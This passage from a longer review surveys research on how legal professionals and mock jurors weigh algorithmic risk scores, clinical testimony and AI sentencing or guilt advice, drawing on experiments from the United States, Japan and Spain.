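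Waggoner and Kennedy measured the trust people reported separately from the trust they showed in their behaviour. They first scored each online worker's agreement with eight statements such as "Using algorithms improves the output quality for organizations." Workers who enjoy thinking hard (those with a high "need for cognition") reported more trust in algorithms, and they also gave the algorithm more weight relative to the survey. Agreeable people reported slightly more trust too, but they didn't give the algorithm extra weight. Stated trust therefore seems to tell us something about behaviour, but not enough to replace measuring it.

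People can also express interest in an algorithm's advice and then rarely use it. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders software that predicts sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest, and tests showed that the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had. Others may have been too busy to change how they worked, an obstacle that survey participants don't face when the advice is already on their screen.

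### Is there really no algorithm aversion?

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that law enforcement and legal professionals do not exhibit algorithm aversion, though at the end of the paper they limit this to uses of algorithms that are already common. Their forecasting experiment supports the conclusion best, because participants gave the algorithm at least as much weight as they gave an experienced judge. The conclusion depends heavily on which people the algorithm was compared with.

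The human sources in the warrant experiment were weak. Kennedy and colleagues note that people looking through mugshots can feel obliged to pick somebody, and that American courts usually want an anonymous tip to be corroborated. It is therefore easy for a program to do as well as such an eyewitness. A trained facial examiner who had studied the same footage would have been a much stronger comparison.

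Lawyers may not consider the experienced judge in the forecasting experiment a stronger comparator, although the judge looks like one. One participant who received a judge's advice had practised law for almost 40 years and recalled a local judge who was "in diapers when I passed the bar". Judges also don't specialise in forecasting reoffending. Probation officers come closer, and in the sentencing experiment the probation officer was more persuasive than the judge or the algorithm. If the forecasting experiment had included a probation officer, the algorithm might not have come first.

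Even the probation officer's lead doesn't establish an aversion to algorithms, because participants knew nothing about the accuracy of either source. They may have assumed that the officer had interviewed the defendant and had information that the algorithm lacked. They were also told that judges had helped to develop the algorithm, which makes the comparison less clear because they may have seen it as more authoritative for that reason.

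The same gap in the evidence makes it hard to say whether participants in the forecasting experiment trusted the algorithm too much. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a review of six American tools for pretrial decisions, including COMPAS, found area-under-the-curve scores between 0.64 and 0.73. A score of 0.70 means that, given a random person who reoffended and a random person who did not, the tool rates the reoffender as the higher risk 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In laboratory comparisons, people forecasting from the same facts have sometimes matched such algorithms and sometimes done worse, so giving an algorithm slightly more weight than one judge is not obviously a mistake.

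The three experiments are good evidence against a strong, general dislike of algorithms among these professionals. They are weaker evidence of algorithm appreciation, since participants favored the algorithm's advice over a judge's in one task but not in another.

### Who took part, and when

Many participants were closer to laypeople than the paper's title suggests. The researchers could not afford to recruit only people who practise criminal law, so the sample could include a paralegal who handles property sales or a student who had never been in court, either of whom would have played a judge in the warrant experiment.

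Kennedy and colleagues found no significant differences between occupations, which makes it less likely that large opposing effects cancelled out in the combined results. But they left judges out of that analysis because there were too few, so the experiments provide very little evidence about judges. The comparisons between other occupations used smaller groups than the main results and could easily have missed modest differences.

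The researchers also did not select people for experience with algorithms. Interviews before the survey suggested that most legal professionals did not realise that the tools they often used were algorithms or AI. This weakens the argument that professionals accept algorithms where they are already common, because familiarity can't make people trust algorithms they don't know they have been using.

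The survey closed on November 12, 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 18 days later. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues later surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), and 112 replied. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), more than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in judicial work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, but most of the profession can no longer be new to it.

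It is hard to guess how that experience would change the results. A lawyer who finds a chatbot useful every day might give an algorithm more weight, while one who has seen a chatbot invent a court case might give it less. Participants in 2022 read about a statistical tool for one narrow task, but the word "algorithm" might now make people think of a general-purpose chatbot. These results are best read as a record of attitudes just before that change.

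### What happens with real decisions

Outside surveys, professionals often overrule algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges frequently depart from risk scores and that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also found that the available evidence does not suggest judges rely on the scores too much. In the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their decisions had about the same error rates as those of judges who did not see one. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time.

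Police officers also seem to put their own judgement first. According to *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023), a summary from the Dutch research project ALGOPOL, officers trusted an AI system's recommendations only when these confirmed what they already thought, and explaining the recommendations did not change that.

These findings fit the forecasting experiment, where most participants gave the advice less than half weight. The studies compared decisions made with and without an algorithm, or an officer's own view with the software's, so they don't show that professionals prefer advice from a person. A judge who overrules a risk score might overrule a probation officer just as often.

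Real decisions also carry consequences that a survey leaves out, such as blame. Legal scholars have worried that judges will follow an algorithm to protect themselves from it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public would blame a judge less for a decision made with an algorithm's advice. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. The judge had received advice from an algorithm, a probation officer, both or neither.

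Participants blamed the judge about 9% more when the judge agreed with the algorithm than when the judge decided alone. This effect was small and did not appear in a later sample, and blame did not differ significantly between the algorithm and other advisers. An algorithm probably would not deflect public criticism from a judge, though judges may expect it to.

Jurors are in a different position from all these professionals. Participants in the forecasting experiment wrote down their own estimate before they saw the advice, and many defended it by citing years of experience. A juror usually has no such experience and hears the machine's conclusion as part of the evidence, before forming a settled view of the case. Jurors might therefore rely more than professionals do on any source that sounds expert, which would not by itself mean that they preferred a machine to a person.

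## Predictions of dangerousness: the statistical score or the clinician's opinion

Police and legal professionals gave an algorithm's advice slightly more weight than a judge's when they forecast new felonies. But in studies of mock jurors given predictions of violence, a psychologist's clinical opinion has often been more persuasive than an actuarial prediction. This is the oldest line of jury research on the question, and it grew out of death penalty cases in Texas, where jurors must decide whether a convicted murderer would remain a danger to society. The prosecution often calls an expert to testify that he would.

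In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld the death sentence of Thomas Barefoot, a Texas man convicted of murdering a police officer. A psychiatrist who had never interviewed Barefoot had testified to a "100% chance" that he would be a continuing threat (Cox, 2014, *Information Processing, Psychopathy, and Juror Decision Making in a Capital Murder Case*). The American Psychiatric Association argued that courts should not admit such testimony. The Court replied that the defence could call its own expert and leave the jury to decide who was right. According to Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, the Court also reasoned that if untrained jurors have to predict dangerousness, mental health professionals can do so too.

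In 2010 the highest criminal court in Texas ruled that a clinical opinion about another defendant, Billie Wayne Coble, was too unreliable to admit. It still upheld his death sentence, because there was no proof that the opinion had influenced the jury. Both rulings rest on assumptions about jurors that an experiment can test.

### How a score is calculated

Suppose researchers follow 2,000 released prisoners for five years and find four recorded facts associated with new violent convictions. They give one point for being under 25 at release, two for an earlier violent conviction, one for having broken parole and one for having attacked a stranger. A 23-year-old who has an earlier conviction for assault, has never broken parole and is in prison for robbing a stranger scores 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4. If 400 prisoners scored 4, and 120 of them were convicted of another violent crime, the forecast for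 him is 120 ÷ 400, or 30%.

Anyone who scores the same file correctly will get the same answer. But the 30% describes the group of people who scored 4, and the method gives no way to tell whether this man is more like the 120 or the other 280.

Real instruments work similarly. The Static-99, which American experts often use to assess sex offenders, has ten items, including age at release and relationship to earlier victims. The examiner adds up the points and uses the total to place the person in a low, moderate or high risk group.

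A psychologist giving a clinical opinion may read the same file and interview the man, but decides from experience how much each fact matters. Another psychologist might weigh the facts differently. A psychologist can also consider things that no scored item covers, such as a serious threat against a particular person. Structured professional judgement is a compromise in which the evaluator works through a standard list of risk factors but decides how to combine them.

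### Which method predicts better

Actuarial instruments predicted sexual, violent and general reoffending more accurately than unstructured professional judgement in a 2009 analysis by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, which combined results for 45,398 sex offenders in 16 countries. Scurich and Krauss (2013) cite the analysis in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors’ Decisions*.

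Critics object that an instrument may work poorly on people unlike those its designers studied, and that a group's rate is an uncertain guide to what one person will do. An instrument also ignores unusual facts about a case. So far, letting experts correct the score for these problems seems to make forecasts worse. Scurich and Krauss describe a study of 100 cases in which clinicians adjusted the score in nearly a third, and the adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

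The more accurate method can still be inaccurate, especially when the event is rare. Cox cites a study of 155 prisoners sentenced to death in Texas. Despite expert predictions of violence, none of them killed again, and only 5.2% committed an assault that caused an injury needing more than first aid. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prisoners will commit such an assault, and an instrument flags 70% of those 50 and 30% of the other 950. It flags 35 prisoners who will commit the assault and 285 who won't, so only about one flagged prisoner in nine is dangerous in this sense. A clinician with worse judgement would be less accurate, but a juror would be right to treat either forecast with caution.

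### The first experiment

Krauss and Sales (2001), in *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making*, tested whether mock jurors could distinguish between the two methods. Undergraduates received information about a Texas-style capital case, including an expert's testimony that the defendant would be dangerous. The expert relied on clinical opinion for some participants and on an actuarial instrument for others.

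Each participant also encountered one of four challenges to the expert. For some, the defence lawyer attacked either the expert's credibility or the substance of the testimony. The others heard from an opposing expert, who used either clinical opinion or actuarial methods.

Participants rated the defendant's dangerousness before and after the testimony. Both kinds of testimony raised the ratings, but clinical opinion raised them more, and the difference remained after the challenges. Krauss and Sales found only limited evidence that the type of challenge mattered. This casts some doubt on the Supreme Court's argument in Barefoot's case, which relied on opposing experts to help jurors recognise weak testimony.

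Participants didn't seem to know that they had favoured one method. According to Cox, they rated both kinds of testimony equally scientific and said that both had affected their verdicts to the same extent. A researcher who measured only stated trust would have concluded that the method made no difference.

Krauss and Lee (2003) repeated the experiment with the same case and let undergraduates discuss it for 15 minutes. Clinical testimony again had more influence than actuarial testimony, and participants who heard it were more confident in their ratings. Actuarial testimony initially raised ratings of the defendant's dangerousness, but they returned to their starting level after the discussion. Perhaps jurors can repeat a psychologist's description of a man more easily than they can defend a percentage to each other. Discussion also lowered participants' opinion of the expert, whichever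 method the expert used.

### Sums and drawings

One explanation for these results is that most people judge a defendant by intuition, and clinical testimony suits intuition better. Krauss, Lieberman and Olson (2004) tested this in *The effects of rational and experiential information processing of expert testimony*, using 163 mock jurors and the same case materials. They drew on a theory that people process information in two ways, one analytical and deliberate, the other quick and emotional.

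The researchers had some participants solve arithmetic problems to put them in an analytical frame of mind, and had the others draw a picture of how they were feeling. When rating the defendant's dangerousness, participants who had done arithmetic gave more weight to the actuarial testimony, while those who had drawn their feelings were more influenced by the clinical testimony. Cox adds that challenges to the clinical expert did not change the second group's ratings.

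If a page of arithmetic can reverse the preference, the preference can't reflect a fixed distrust of statistics. But later experiments make this reversal look fragile. Cox describes several, all of which used written instructions to set participants' frame of mind.

Lieberman, Krauss and colleagues (2007) had the judge in a sex offender case tell mock jurors either to reason analytically or to follow their feelings. As expected, those told to follow their feelings rated the man as more dangerous after clinical testimony than after actuarial testimony. But women rated him as a high risk whatever the instructions or testimony. Two years later, Lieberman and Krauss found that when the expert called the man a psychopath, participants in the analytical group were more persuaded by clinical testimony, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This did not happen when the diagnosis was "pedophile".

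Cox's own experiment, which had more participants than the 2004 study, found that instructions to be rational or to trust one's gut had no effect on verdicts or ratings of dangerousness. A one-sentence instruction from a judge may influence jurors less than the several minutes of arithmetic used in the 2004 study. But judges give real jurors instructions rather than arithmetic, so the 2004 result offers courts little practical help.

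### Jurors who are not students

Much of the later work was about sexually violent predator hearings rather than murder trials. About 20 American states let the government keep a sex offender confined after his prison sentence ends. The state usually has to prove that he has committed or been charged with a sexual offence, that he has a mental abnormality or personality disorder, and that this makes him likely to offend again. The last point is often the main dispute, so the expert's forecast is central.

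Students may be a poor guide to how jurors decide these cases. *Reality check* (McCabe, Krauss and Lieberman, 2010) compared 138 students with 240 mock jurors chosen to be more representative of real ones. Participants watched a video of a hearing that included cross-examination, closing arguments and the judge's instructions. The representative group was more punitive than the students and more persuaded by clinical testimony. Students scored higher on a measure of how much people enjoy analytical thinking, which might explain the difference. However, these scores no longer predicted the verdict in either group once the researchers accounted for participants' confidence in their verdicts.

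In *Dangerously Misunderstood* (2012), the same three researchers looked more closely at representative jurors. They were more likely to favour confinement after clinical testimony than after actuarial testimony, whether they usually preferred analysis or intuition. They were also more confident in their verdicts. Like the students in 2001, they rated the two kinds of testimony as equally scientific and influential.

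This is the best evidence that the preference is not limited to undergraduates. It is not fully independent, though, because the 2010 and 2012 papers have the same authors and concern the same kind of hearing, and Krauss took part in every experiment described so far that found the preference.

### Experiments that did not find the preference

Guy and Edens (2003), in *Juror decision‐making in a mock sexually violent predator trial*, gave 172 undergraduates a written case summary with experts for both sides. Depending on the version, the experts relied on clinical opinion, an actuarial assessment or ratings of psychopathy (a personality disorder marked by callousness and lack of remorse). Guy and Edens found little evidence, among either men or women, that clinical testimony persuades people more than actuarial testimony. Women, but not men, judged the man on trial more severely when the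 prosecution's expert called him a "high risk psychopath" than when the expert used another method to call him high risk.

With about 57 people per method, this experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 27 points on a 100-point scale, as in Cox's study, the margin of error for comparing two methods would be about 10 points either way, and larger when men and women are analyzed separately.

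Cox's experiment was larger, with 136 students and 123 online workers. Participants read about a murder case based on Coble's, in which the prosecution's expert called the defendant a psychopath who was likely to be violent and the defence's expert disagreed. In one version, the prosecution's expert relied on clinical opinion and the defence's on standard risk measures. In the other, they swapped methods. This design should have magnified any preference, because if jurors prefer clinical opinion, the swap should both help one side and hurt the other.

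The swap had no effect on whether participants chose death or life in prison. They put the chance of future violence at 60% when the prosecution presented the clinical opinion and 53% when it presented the actuarial one. This difference is in the same direction as Krauss and Sales found, but it is not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06), and the data are consistent with anything from no difference to about 13 points. The clinical opinion did make the defendant seem significantly more psychopathic, with an average rating of 74 out of 100, compared with 68 for the actuarial one.

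These jurors may have been far too pessimistic. On average, they gave the defendant a 56% chance of committing another violent crime in prison, but only 5.2% of the Texas prisoners had committed a serious assault. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap between them is many times larger than the gap between the results for the two methods.

Scurich and Krauss came closest to varying only the method of prediction. They recruited 362 online workers to read about a man nearing the end of a ten-year sentence for molesting his daughter and stepdaughter. A psychologist who had interviewed the man for about six hours reported the offender's Static-99 risk group, his own clinical opinion, both or neither. The psychologist said he based his opinion on exactly the same ten facts as the Static-99, and he gave no reasons for it. The table shows the share of participants who voted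 to confine the man in each of the nine versions, with about 40 people in each.

| | No score | Score: low risk | Score: high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical opinion | 89% | 78% | 100% |
| Clinical opinion: low risk | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| Clinical opinion: high risk | 87% | 85% | 92% |

Among participants who heard only one assessment, 90% voted for confinement after a score and 81% after a clinical opinion. The difference favours the score but was not significant. However, 89% of those who heard no assessment voted for confinement, so neither method could raise the rate much. The rate could fall further than it could rise, and a low score and a low clinical opinion lowered it by about the same amount.

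When the two methods disagreed, participants seem to have followed whichever assessment warned of danger. 88% voted for confinement when the score was high and the clinician's opinion was low, and 85% did when the score was low and the opinion was high. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by 15 points or more, but there is no sign that either method had more influence.

Their ratings of the assessments follow the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated the acceptability of the statistical score at 8.5 when it indicated high risk and 6.4 when it indicated low risk. They rated the clinical opinion at 8.3 and 6.6. Scurich and Krauss call this motivated reasoning, in which people accept evidence that supports the outcome they want and find fault with evidence that does not. That may be right, but the ratings could also be reasonable. Someone who has just learned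 that a man molested two small children has a reason to think him dangerous, and may sensibly doubt a method that produces a low-risk result.

### What real jurors report

Two studies of real jurors suggest that expert forecasts matter less in court than in experiments. *Expert Testimony in Capital Sentencing* used answers from 214 jurors in South Carolina death penalty cases. Jurors who had heard a psychiatric witness for the state were not significantly more likely to think the defendant would be violent if he lived. Cox reports that Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) studied jurors after 26 sexually violent predator trials and found that the men's scores on the Static-99 and two other measures did not significantly predict how dangerous jurors thought the men were.

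Neither study could assign testimony at random. Prosecutors choose when to call a psychiatrist, and they may do so mainly when their other evidence of dangerousness is weak, which would hide an effect of the testimony. States also tend to seek confinement for men with worrying records, so the scores at those 26 trials may have been too similar to distinguish one man from another. The second study is consistent with the finding that actuarial evidence has little influence, but it doesn't show that clinical opinion would have had more.

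### Is this algorithm aversion?

The Krauss results fit the definition in one respect. Clinicians are generally less accurate than actuarial instruments, so mock jurors who follow clinical opinion more closely are giving less weight to the more accurate method.

In every one of these experiments, a human expert presents the actuarial prediction, and may also have interviewed the defendant. The comparison is closer to one between two experts, one relying on judgement and the other on a formula, so jurors who prefer the first are not choosing a person over a machine. They might dislike the second expert for seeming not to think, without having a low opinion of the formula.

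The testimony also differs in content. A clinician can describe how the defendant talked about his victim, while an actuarial expert describes what happened to other people with similar records. Vivid details about one man are easier to remember and discuss than a rate for a group, and they would be just as vivid if a computer had selected them.

People also have trouble interpreting numbers. In an experiment that Scurich and Krauss cite, people made different decisions about confining a patient depending on whether they read that he had a 24% chance of being violent or a 76% chance of not being violent. Someone who struggles with percentages may give little weight to one even if it comes from a clinician.

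Jurors may also assume that the clinician learned something in an interview that the score leaves out. Participants may have made the same assumption about the probation officer's sentencing advice.

Presentation probably explains a good part of the preference for clinical opinion. When Scurich and Krauss gave both methods the same ten facts, replaced percentages with risk groups and removed all the reasons, clinical opinion had no visible advantage. Cox, who took care to make the actuarial testimony easy to follow, found only a small one. These experiments used different cases and participants, so comparing them can't settle the matter. Researchers would have to give some mock jurors a clinician's opinion stated only as a percentage, and others a statistical forecast with a vivid account of the defendant's life.

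### The same forecast from an analyst or a model

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), researchers at the University of Toronto, removed these differences in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, though not in a criminal case. They asked 179 American online workers to evaluate forecasts of whether bank customers would repay a loan. Some read that the forecasts came from a "credit analyst" and others that they came from a "statistical model". Both groups saw the same ten customers and otherwise identical wording.

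For each customer, participants saw a short profile and the predicted chance of repayment. They guessed whether the prediction was right, with a small bonus for the best guessers, and then learned whether the customer had repaid. Four of the ten predictions were wrong, each time because a customer who repaid had been rated a bad risk. For about half of the participants, the four wrongly rated customers were two men and two women, while for the rest they were all women.

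At the end, participants rated the model lower than the analyst on every measure. The gaps were 0.27 standard deviations for accuracy, 0.33 for fairness, 0.41 for how well participants understood the predictions and 0.53 for whether their own bank should use the predictor. With fewer than 100 people per group, the accuracy gap is about as large as chance could produce, but the gap for use by a bank is much harder to attribute to chance.

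Participants had watched both predictors get the same six customers right and the same number wrong, so they had no reason to think the analyst had done better. Neither predictor explained its reasoning. Perhaps participants who found the analyst easier to understand were imagining how a person would read the profile, and could not imagine how a model would process it.

Participants rated the two predictors about equally before the first mistake, so the model's lower ratings did not come from an initial distrust of models. Both ratings fell after the mistake, but the model's fell further. When the errors were biased, the model's accuracy rating dropped 0.71 standard deviations more than the analyst's after the first one. When they were unbiased, the model's rating also dropped more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each of the four groups had only about 45 people, so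 some of the contrast between the biased and unbiased versions could be due to chance.

The written comments show a similar double standard. Of the comments that fitted one of the researchers' themes, 25% of those about the analyst included praise, compared with 6% of those about the model. Two participants who saw the analyst reject every woman who would have repaid called the analyst fair, while one who saw the model do the same called it "pretty sexist". Participants may have thought that an analyst's run of mistakes could be bad luck, while a model that rejects creditworthy women will keep doing so until somebody changes it. If so, they had some reason to judge the model more harshly for the same errors.

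This experiment isolates the effect of the source much better than the courtroom studies do, but it measures only stated trust. Participants did not have to decide whether to lend money, let alone whether to confine or execute someone.

When the gap appears may matter most for jurors. They usually hear one forecast about one defendant and never learn whether it comes true, much like people in the Toronto experiment at the stage when they rated the model and the analyst alike. But a defence lawyer can bring up past mistakes. Researchers have published error rates for instruments such as the Static-99, while few clinicians have kept count of their own errors, so these questions could do more damage to the statistical method, which is usually more accurate.

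## AI advice to mock jurors on guilt and sentence

Researchers in Japan and Spain have tested AI that gives advice on guilt or sentence, rather than evidence such as a forecast of dangerousness, which jurors must still decide how to act on. In the Japanese experiments, mock jurors received opposite sentencing recommendations from an AI and a judge. In the Spanish experiments, laypeople saw an AI's estimate of how likely a defendant was to be guilty, which the researchers made wrong a third of the time.

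### Judges and citizens on one panel

In most American trials, the jury decides whether the defendant is guilty and a judge chooses the sentence. Japan sends its most serious cases to a mixed panel, usually three professional judges and six citizens, called saiban-in, who are chosen for that one case. The judges and citizens decide the facts, the law and the sentence together, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Saiban-in trials*. The majority must include at least one judge and one citizen, so the six citizens can't outvote the three judges on their own.

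According to UNAFEI (2026), a United Nations institute in Tokyo that trains criminal justice officials, the law that created Japan's panels of lay and professional judges came into force in May 2009, and the panels hear evidence about guilt and sentence in a single trial. Lay judges therefore already discuss the sentence with experienced judges. If courts introduced an AI adviser, lay judges would have to weigh its recommendation against the views of those judges.

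### A judge and an AI that always disagree

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, tested whether people would follow advice from a judge or an AI. They registered their methods in advance and ran two online experiments in December 2023 with Japanese adults from a research company's panel.

Participants in the first experiment read that they were jurors deciding whether a woman who had killed her husband should go to prison or receive a suspended sentence. Half read a version with mitigating circumstances, in which the husband had regularly beaten her and she strangled him in his sleep to escape. The rest read that she strangled him because she was fed up with his chronic illness.

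Participants also read the views of a veteran judge and an AI trained on a great deal of case law. In half of the versions, the judge favoured prison and the AI favoured a suspended sentence, and in the other half their views were reversed. Participants gave their own decision on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

The instructions said that the judge and the AI had the same information about the defendant. This avoids a problem with earlier experiments, in which people may have assumed that a clinician or probation officer knew something the algorithm did not.

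The second experiment had new participants and a new case, in which an unemployed man killed his elderly mother. In one version she had terminal cancer and wanted to die. In the other, he resented being told to leave the house.

Watamura and colleagues predicted that people would side with the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, because people tend to think AI can't understand emotions. They cite two earlier studies consistent with this. In one, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, people rated a human judge's procedure as fairer than a robot judge's in consumer, bail and sentencing cases. In the other, by Yalcin and colleagues, people imagining a divorce trusted a human judge more. But in both studies, people gave opinions of a judge who would decide the case alone. Neither study measured how much a judge's advice changed people's own decisions.

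The table shows the results. *F* is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation expected from chance alone, and it averages about 1 when there is no real effect.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 1,735 | 1,731 |
| Passed the attention checks | 787 | 860 |
| Average rating with mitigating circumstances | 3.43 | 3.64 |
| Average rating without them | 5.20 | 5.98 |
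| Effect of who recommended prison | *F*(1,783) = 0.10, *p* = 0.75 | *F*(1,856) = 2.73, *p* = 0.10 |
| Did that effect depend on the circumstances? | *F*(1,783) = 0.49, *p* = 0.49 | *F*(1,856) = 0.16, *p* = 0.69 |

Participants were much more lenient when there were mitigating circumstances, but it made no significant difference whether the judge or the AI recommended prison. Neither experiment supported the prediction.

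The published figures imply that switching the advisers changed the average rating by about 0.05 points in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second, with margins of error of roughly 0.3 points either way. The mitigating circumstances changed it by 1.8 and 2.3 points, respectively. If participants preferred one adviser, that preference had little effect on their decisions.

### Half the participants left out

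Watamura and colleagues asked participants three true-or-false questions about the case, such as whether the woman had used a knife, and excluded everyone who got any wrong. That removed 55% of participants in the first experiment and 50% in the second. The main text covers only those who passed, and the appendices repeat the analysis for all participants.

The full sample is a useful check, but finding no difference in it would be weaker evidence than finding none among attentive participants. People who skim the case can't react to a recommendation they didn't take in, so including them should make any effect of the adviser look smaller.

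Excluding people after they have read different versions is a more serious concern, because it can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. After exclusions, the four groups in the first experiment had between 168 and 233 people. If the groups started out about equal, the share who passed ranged from roughly 39% to 54%, which is more variation than chance would usually produce. The questions may have been harder for one version of the killing, which would not bias the comparison between judge and AI. But exclusions could bias it if they depended on which adviser recommended prison. In that case, the full-sample analysis would be safer because it keeps the groups as they were assigned.

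Watamura and colleagues also do not describe checking whether participants remembered who had recommended what. Some participants could have remembered the rope but forgotten whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison.

### Equal trust or no trust at all

Watamura and colleagues conclude that participants deferred to the judge and the AI equally, but their data are just as consistent with participants ignoring both.

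Suppose the average rating would be *b* with no advice, the judge's recommendation moves it by *J* points towards whatever the judge wants, and the AI's moves it by *A* points. Then:

judge wants prison, AI wants a suspended sentence: *b* + *J* − *A*

judge wants a suspended sentence, AI wants prison: *b* − *J* + *A*

difference between the groups: 2(*J* − *A*)

The experiments show that *J* and *A* are close, probably within about a quarter of a point of each other, but not whether they are large or small. The difference would be zero if each adviser moved people by 2 points, and also if neither moved them at all.

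All four groups in each experiment received conflicting advice. Adding a group without advice might not be enough to show whether the advice had an effect. If the judge and the AI influence participants equally in opposite directions, the average stays at *b*, the same as without advice. The added group would reveal an effect only if a recommendation of prison had more influence than a recommendation of leniency, or if the advice changed how spread out the answers were. For example, if half of the participants followed the judge and half followed the AI, more answers would fall near 1 and 8.

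A better remedy is to have the judge and the AI both recommend prison in one group and both recommend a suspended sentence in another. The difference between those groups is 2(*J* + *A*). Researchers who knew both *J* − *A* and *J* + *A* could work out each adviser's influence, as long as the two effects simply add up. They could also ask jurors for a rating before and after the advice.

Another possible explanation is that participants decided for themselves and then credited whichever adviser agreed with them. Someone who pitied the abused wife could follow the judge in one version and the AI in the other without caring about the source. Similarly, Scurich and Krauss found that mock jurors rated forecasts of dangerousness more highly when the forecasts pointed towards danger. The large effect of the mitigating circumstances fits this explanation, but it would also fit if both advisers had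 some influence.

Neither adviser explained its recommendation, whereas a real judge on a mixed panel would argue for one during deliberation. Reasons may matter for the AI too. An article from the Japanese Psychological Association (2025) describes Japanese research in which acceptance of AI judges depended heavily on whether people could see how the AI decides, as well as on how well it performs. A judge who gives reasons might influence participants more than an AI that doesn't, but that would show a preference for reasons as much as for people.

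Watamura and colleagues suggest that familiarity with tools such as ChatGPT may have made participants less suspicious of AI, though this is hard to test without comparable results from earlier years. They also suggest that journals may publish studies that find aversion more readily than studies that find nothing. That is a good reason to take these experiments seriously despite their limits, because registering the methods in advance makes it harder to withhold or reshape a disappointing result. The experiments are good evidence against a strong preference for a judge's advice over an AI's. They agree with the sentencing experiment on police and legal professionals, where advice from a judge and from an algorithm had similar effects. However, they do not support the more optimistic claim that jurors would give an AI's opinion real and equal consideration.

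### A robot adviser in a robbery-homicide case

Other Japanese experiments suggest that mock jurors do use this kind of advice. Watamura and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Hayashi, Wakabayashi and Nishida in which members of the public acted as jurors and sentenced a defendant in a robbery-homicide case. Participants deferred to the sentences requested by both human experts and an AI, but deferred more to the human experts for heavier sentences in more crucial decisions.

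Watamura and colleagues do not say how large that difference was. The original paper's title refers to "sequential suggestions", so the order in which participants heard the advisers may also have mattered.

Hayashi et al. gave participants a case, reference material on similar cases, and sentences suggested by a robotic expert system and by a human. When the reference material was adequate, participants tended to agree with the robot much as they did with human experts, and in some cases they may have found it more trustworthy. In *Experimental Investigation on the Influence of Prior Knowledge of a Decision-support Robot* (2020), some participants first attended a lecture on how such a system reasons from similar past cases. The lecture did not significantly change participants' responses, although some who attended followed the robot more closely.

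Watamura's murder cases showed no preference for the human adviser, which is odd if people do trust a human more when the stakes are high. That preference may apply only to severe punishment. One adviser always argued for prison and the other for leniency, so if participants found the judge more convincing on prison and the AI more convincing on leniency by the same amount, the two preferences would cancel out. Participants also chose between prison and no prison, whereas the robbery-homicide experiment was about how heavy the sentence should be. A juror may want a human to share responsibility for adding years to a sentence, but nobody has tested that explanation.

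### An AI that contradicts the witnesses

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI could lead people away from what witnesses said. It did not compare an AI with a person. The participants were laypeople who judged guilt from written testimony, without a trial or deliberation.

The first experiment had 150 participants from Spain. Each read three short cases, about a homicide, threats and trespassing, with seven witness statements per case. In each case, the statements all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. Other people had rated the statements beforehand to establish which way they pointed.

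A fictitious AI then rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Participants did not learn how accurate the AI was.

One group of 76 people saw the AI's assessment first and clicked a button to confirm or modify it. On the next screen, which no longer showed the assessment, they gave their own judgement of whether the probability of guilt was high, medium or low. The other group of 74 gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or modified it. The table shows the results for the case where the AI was wrong.

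| | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement matched the witnesses | 37% | 66% |
| Confirmed or modified the AI's assessment so that it matched the witnesses | 34% | 43% |
| Accepted the AI's assessment | 20% | 14% |
| Changed it to "medium" | 46% | 43% |

The first row shows the AI's influence most clearly. People who had not yet seen the AI's mistaken advice were nearly twice as likely as those who had to judge the case as the witnesses suggested. They served as a control group without advice, which Watamura's experiments lacked.

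Agudo and colleagues counted only 25 of the 150 as complying with the AI, which they describe as a lack of excessive compliance. But the last row, which follows from their other figures, shows that many participants moved to "medium". The AI made them unsure more than it persuaded them, so counting only full agreement would have missed most of its effect.

The AI seemed to help in the two cases it assessed correctly. Of the people who saw its assessments before judging, 63% got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. This benefit did not clearly reappear in the second experiment.

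### Nine cases and a finer scale

Agudo and colleagues registered their second, larger experiment in advance. In it, 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain, judged nine cases each. The AI was wrong in three cases, but never in the first, so that participants would have some confidence in it. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements, leaving five clear ones per case, and participants gave their own rating of guilt from 0 to 100.

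| Average judgement of guilt | Before seeing the AI | After seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses point to innocence, AI wrongly says guilt is likely | 18 | 28 |
| Witnesses point to guilt, AI wrongly says guilt is unlikely | 80 | 71 |
| Witnesses point to innocence, AI agrees | 19 | 17 |
| Witnesses point to guilt, AI agrees | 78 | 81 |

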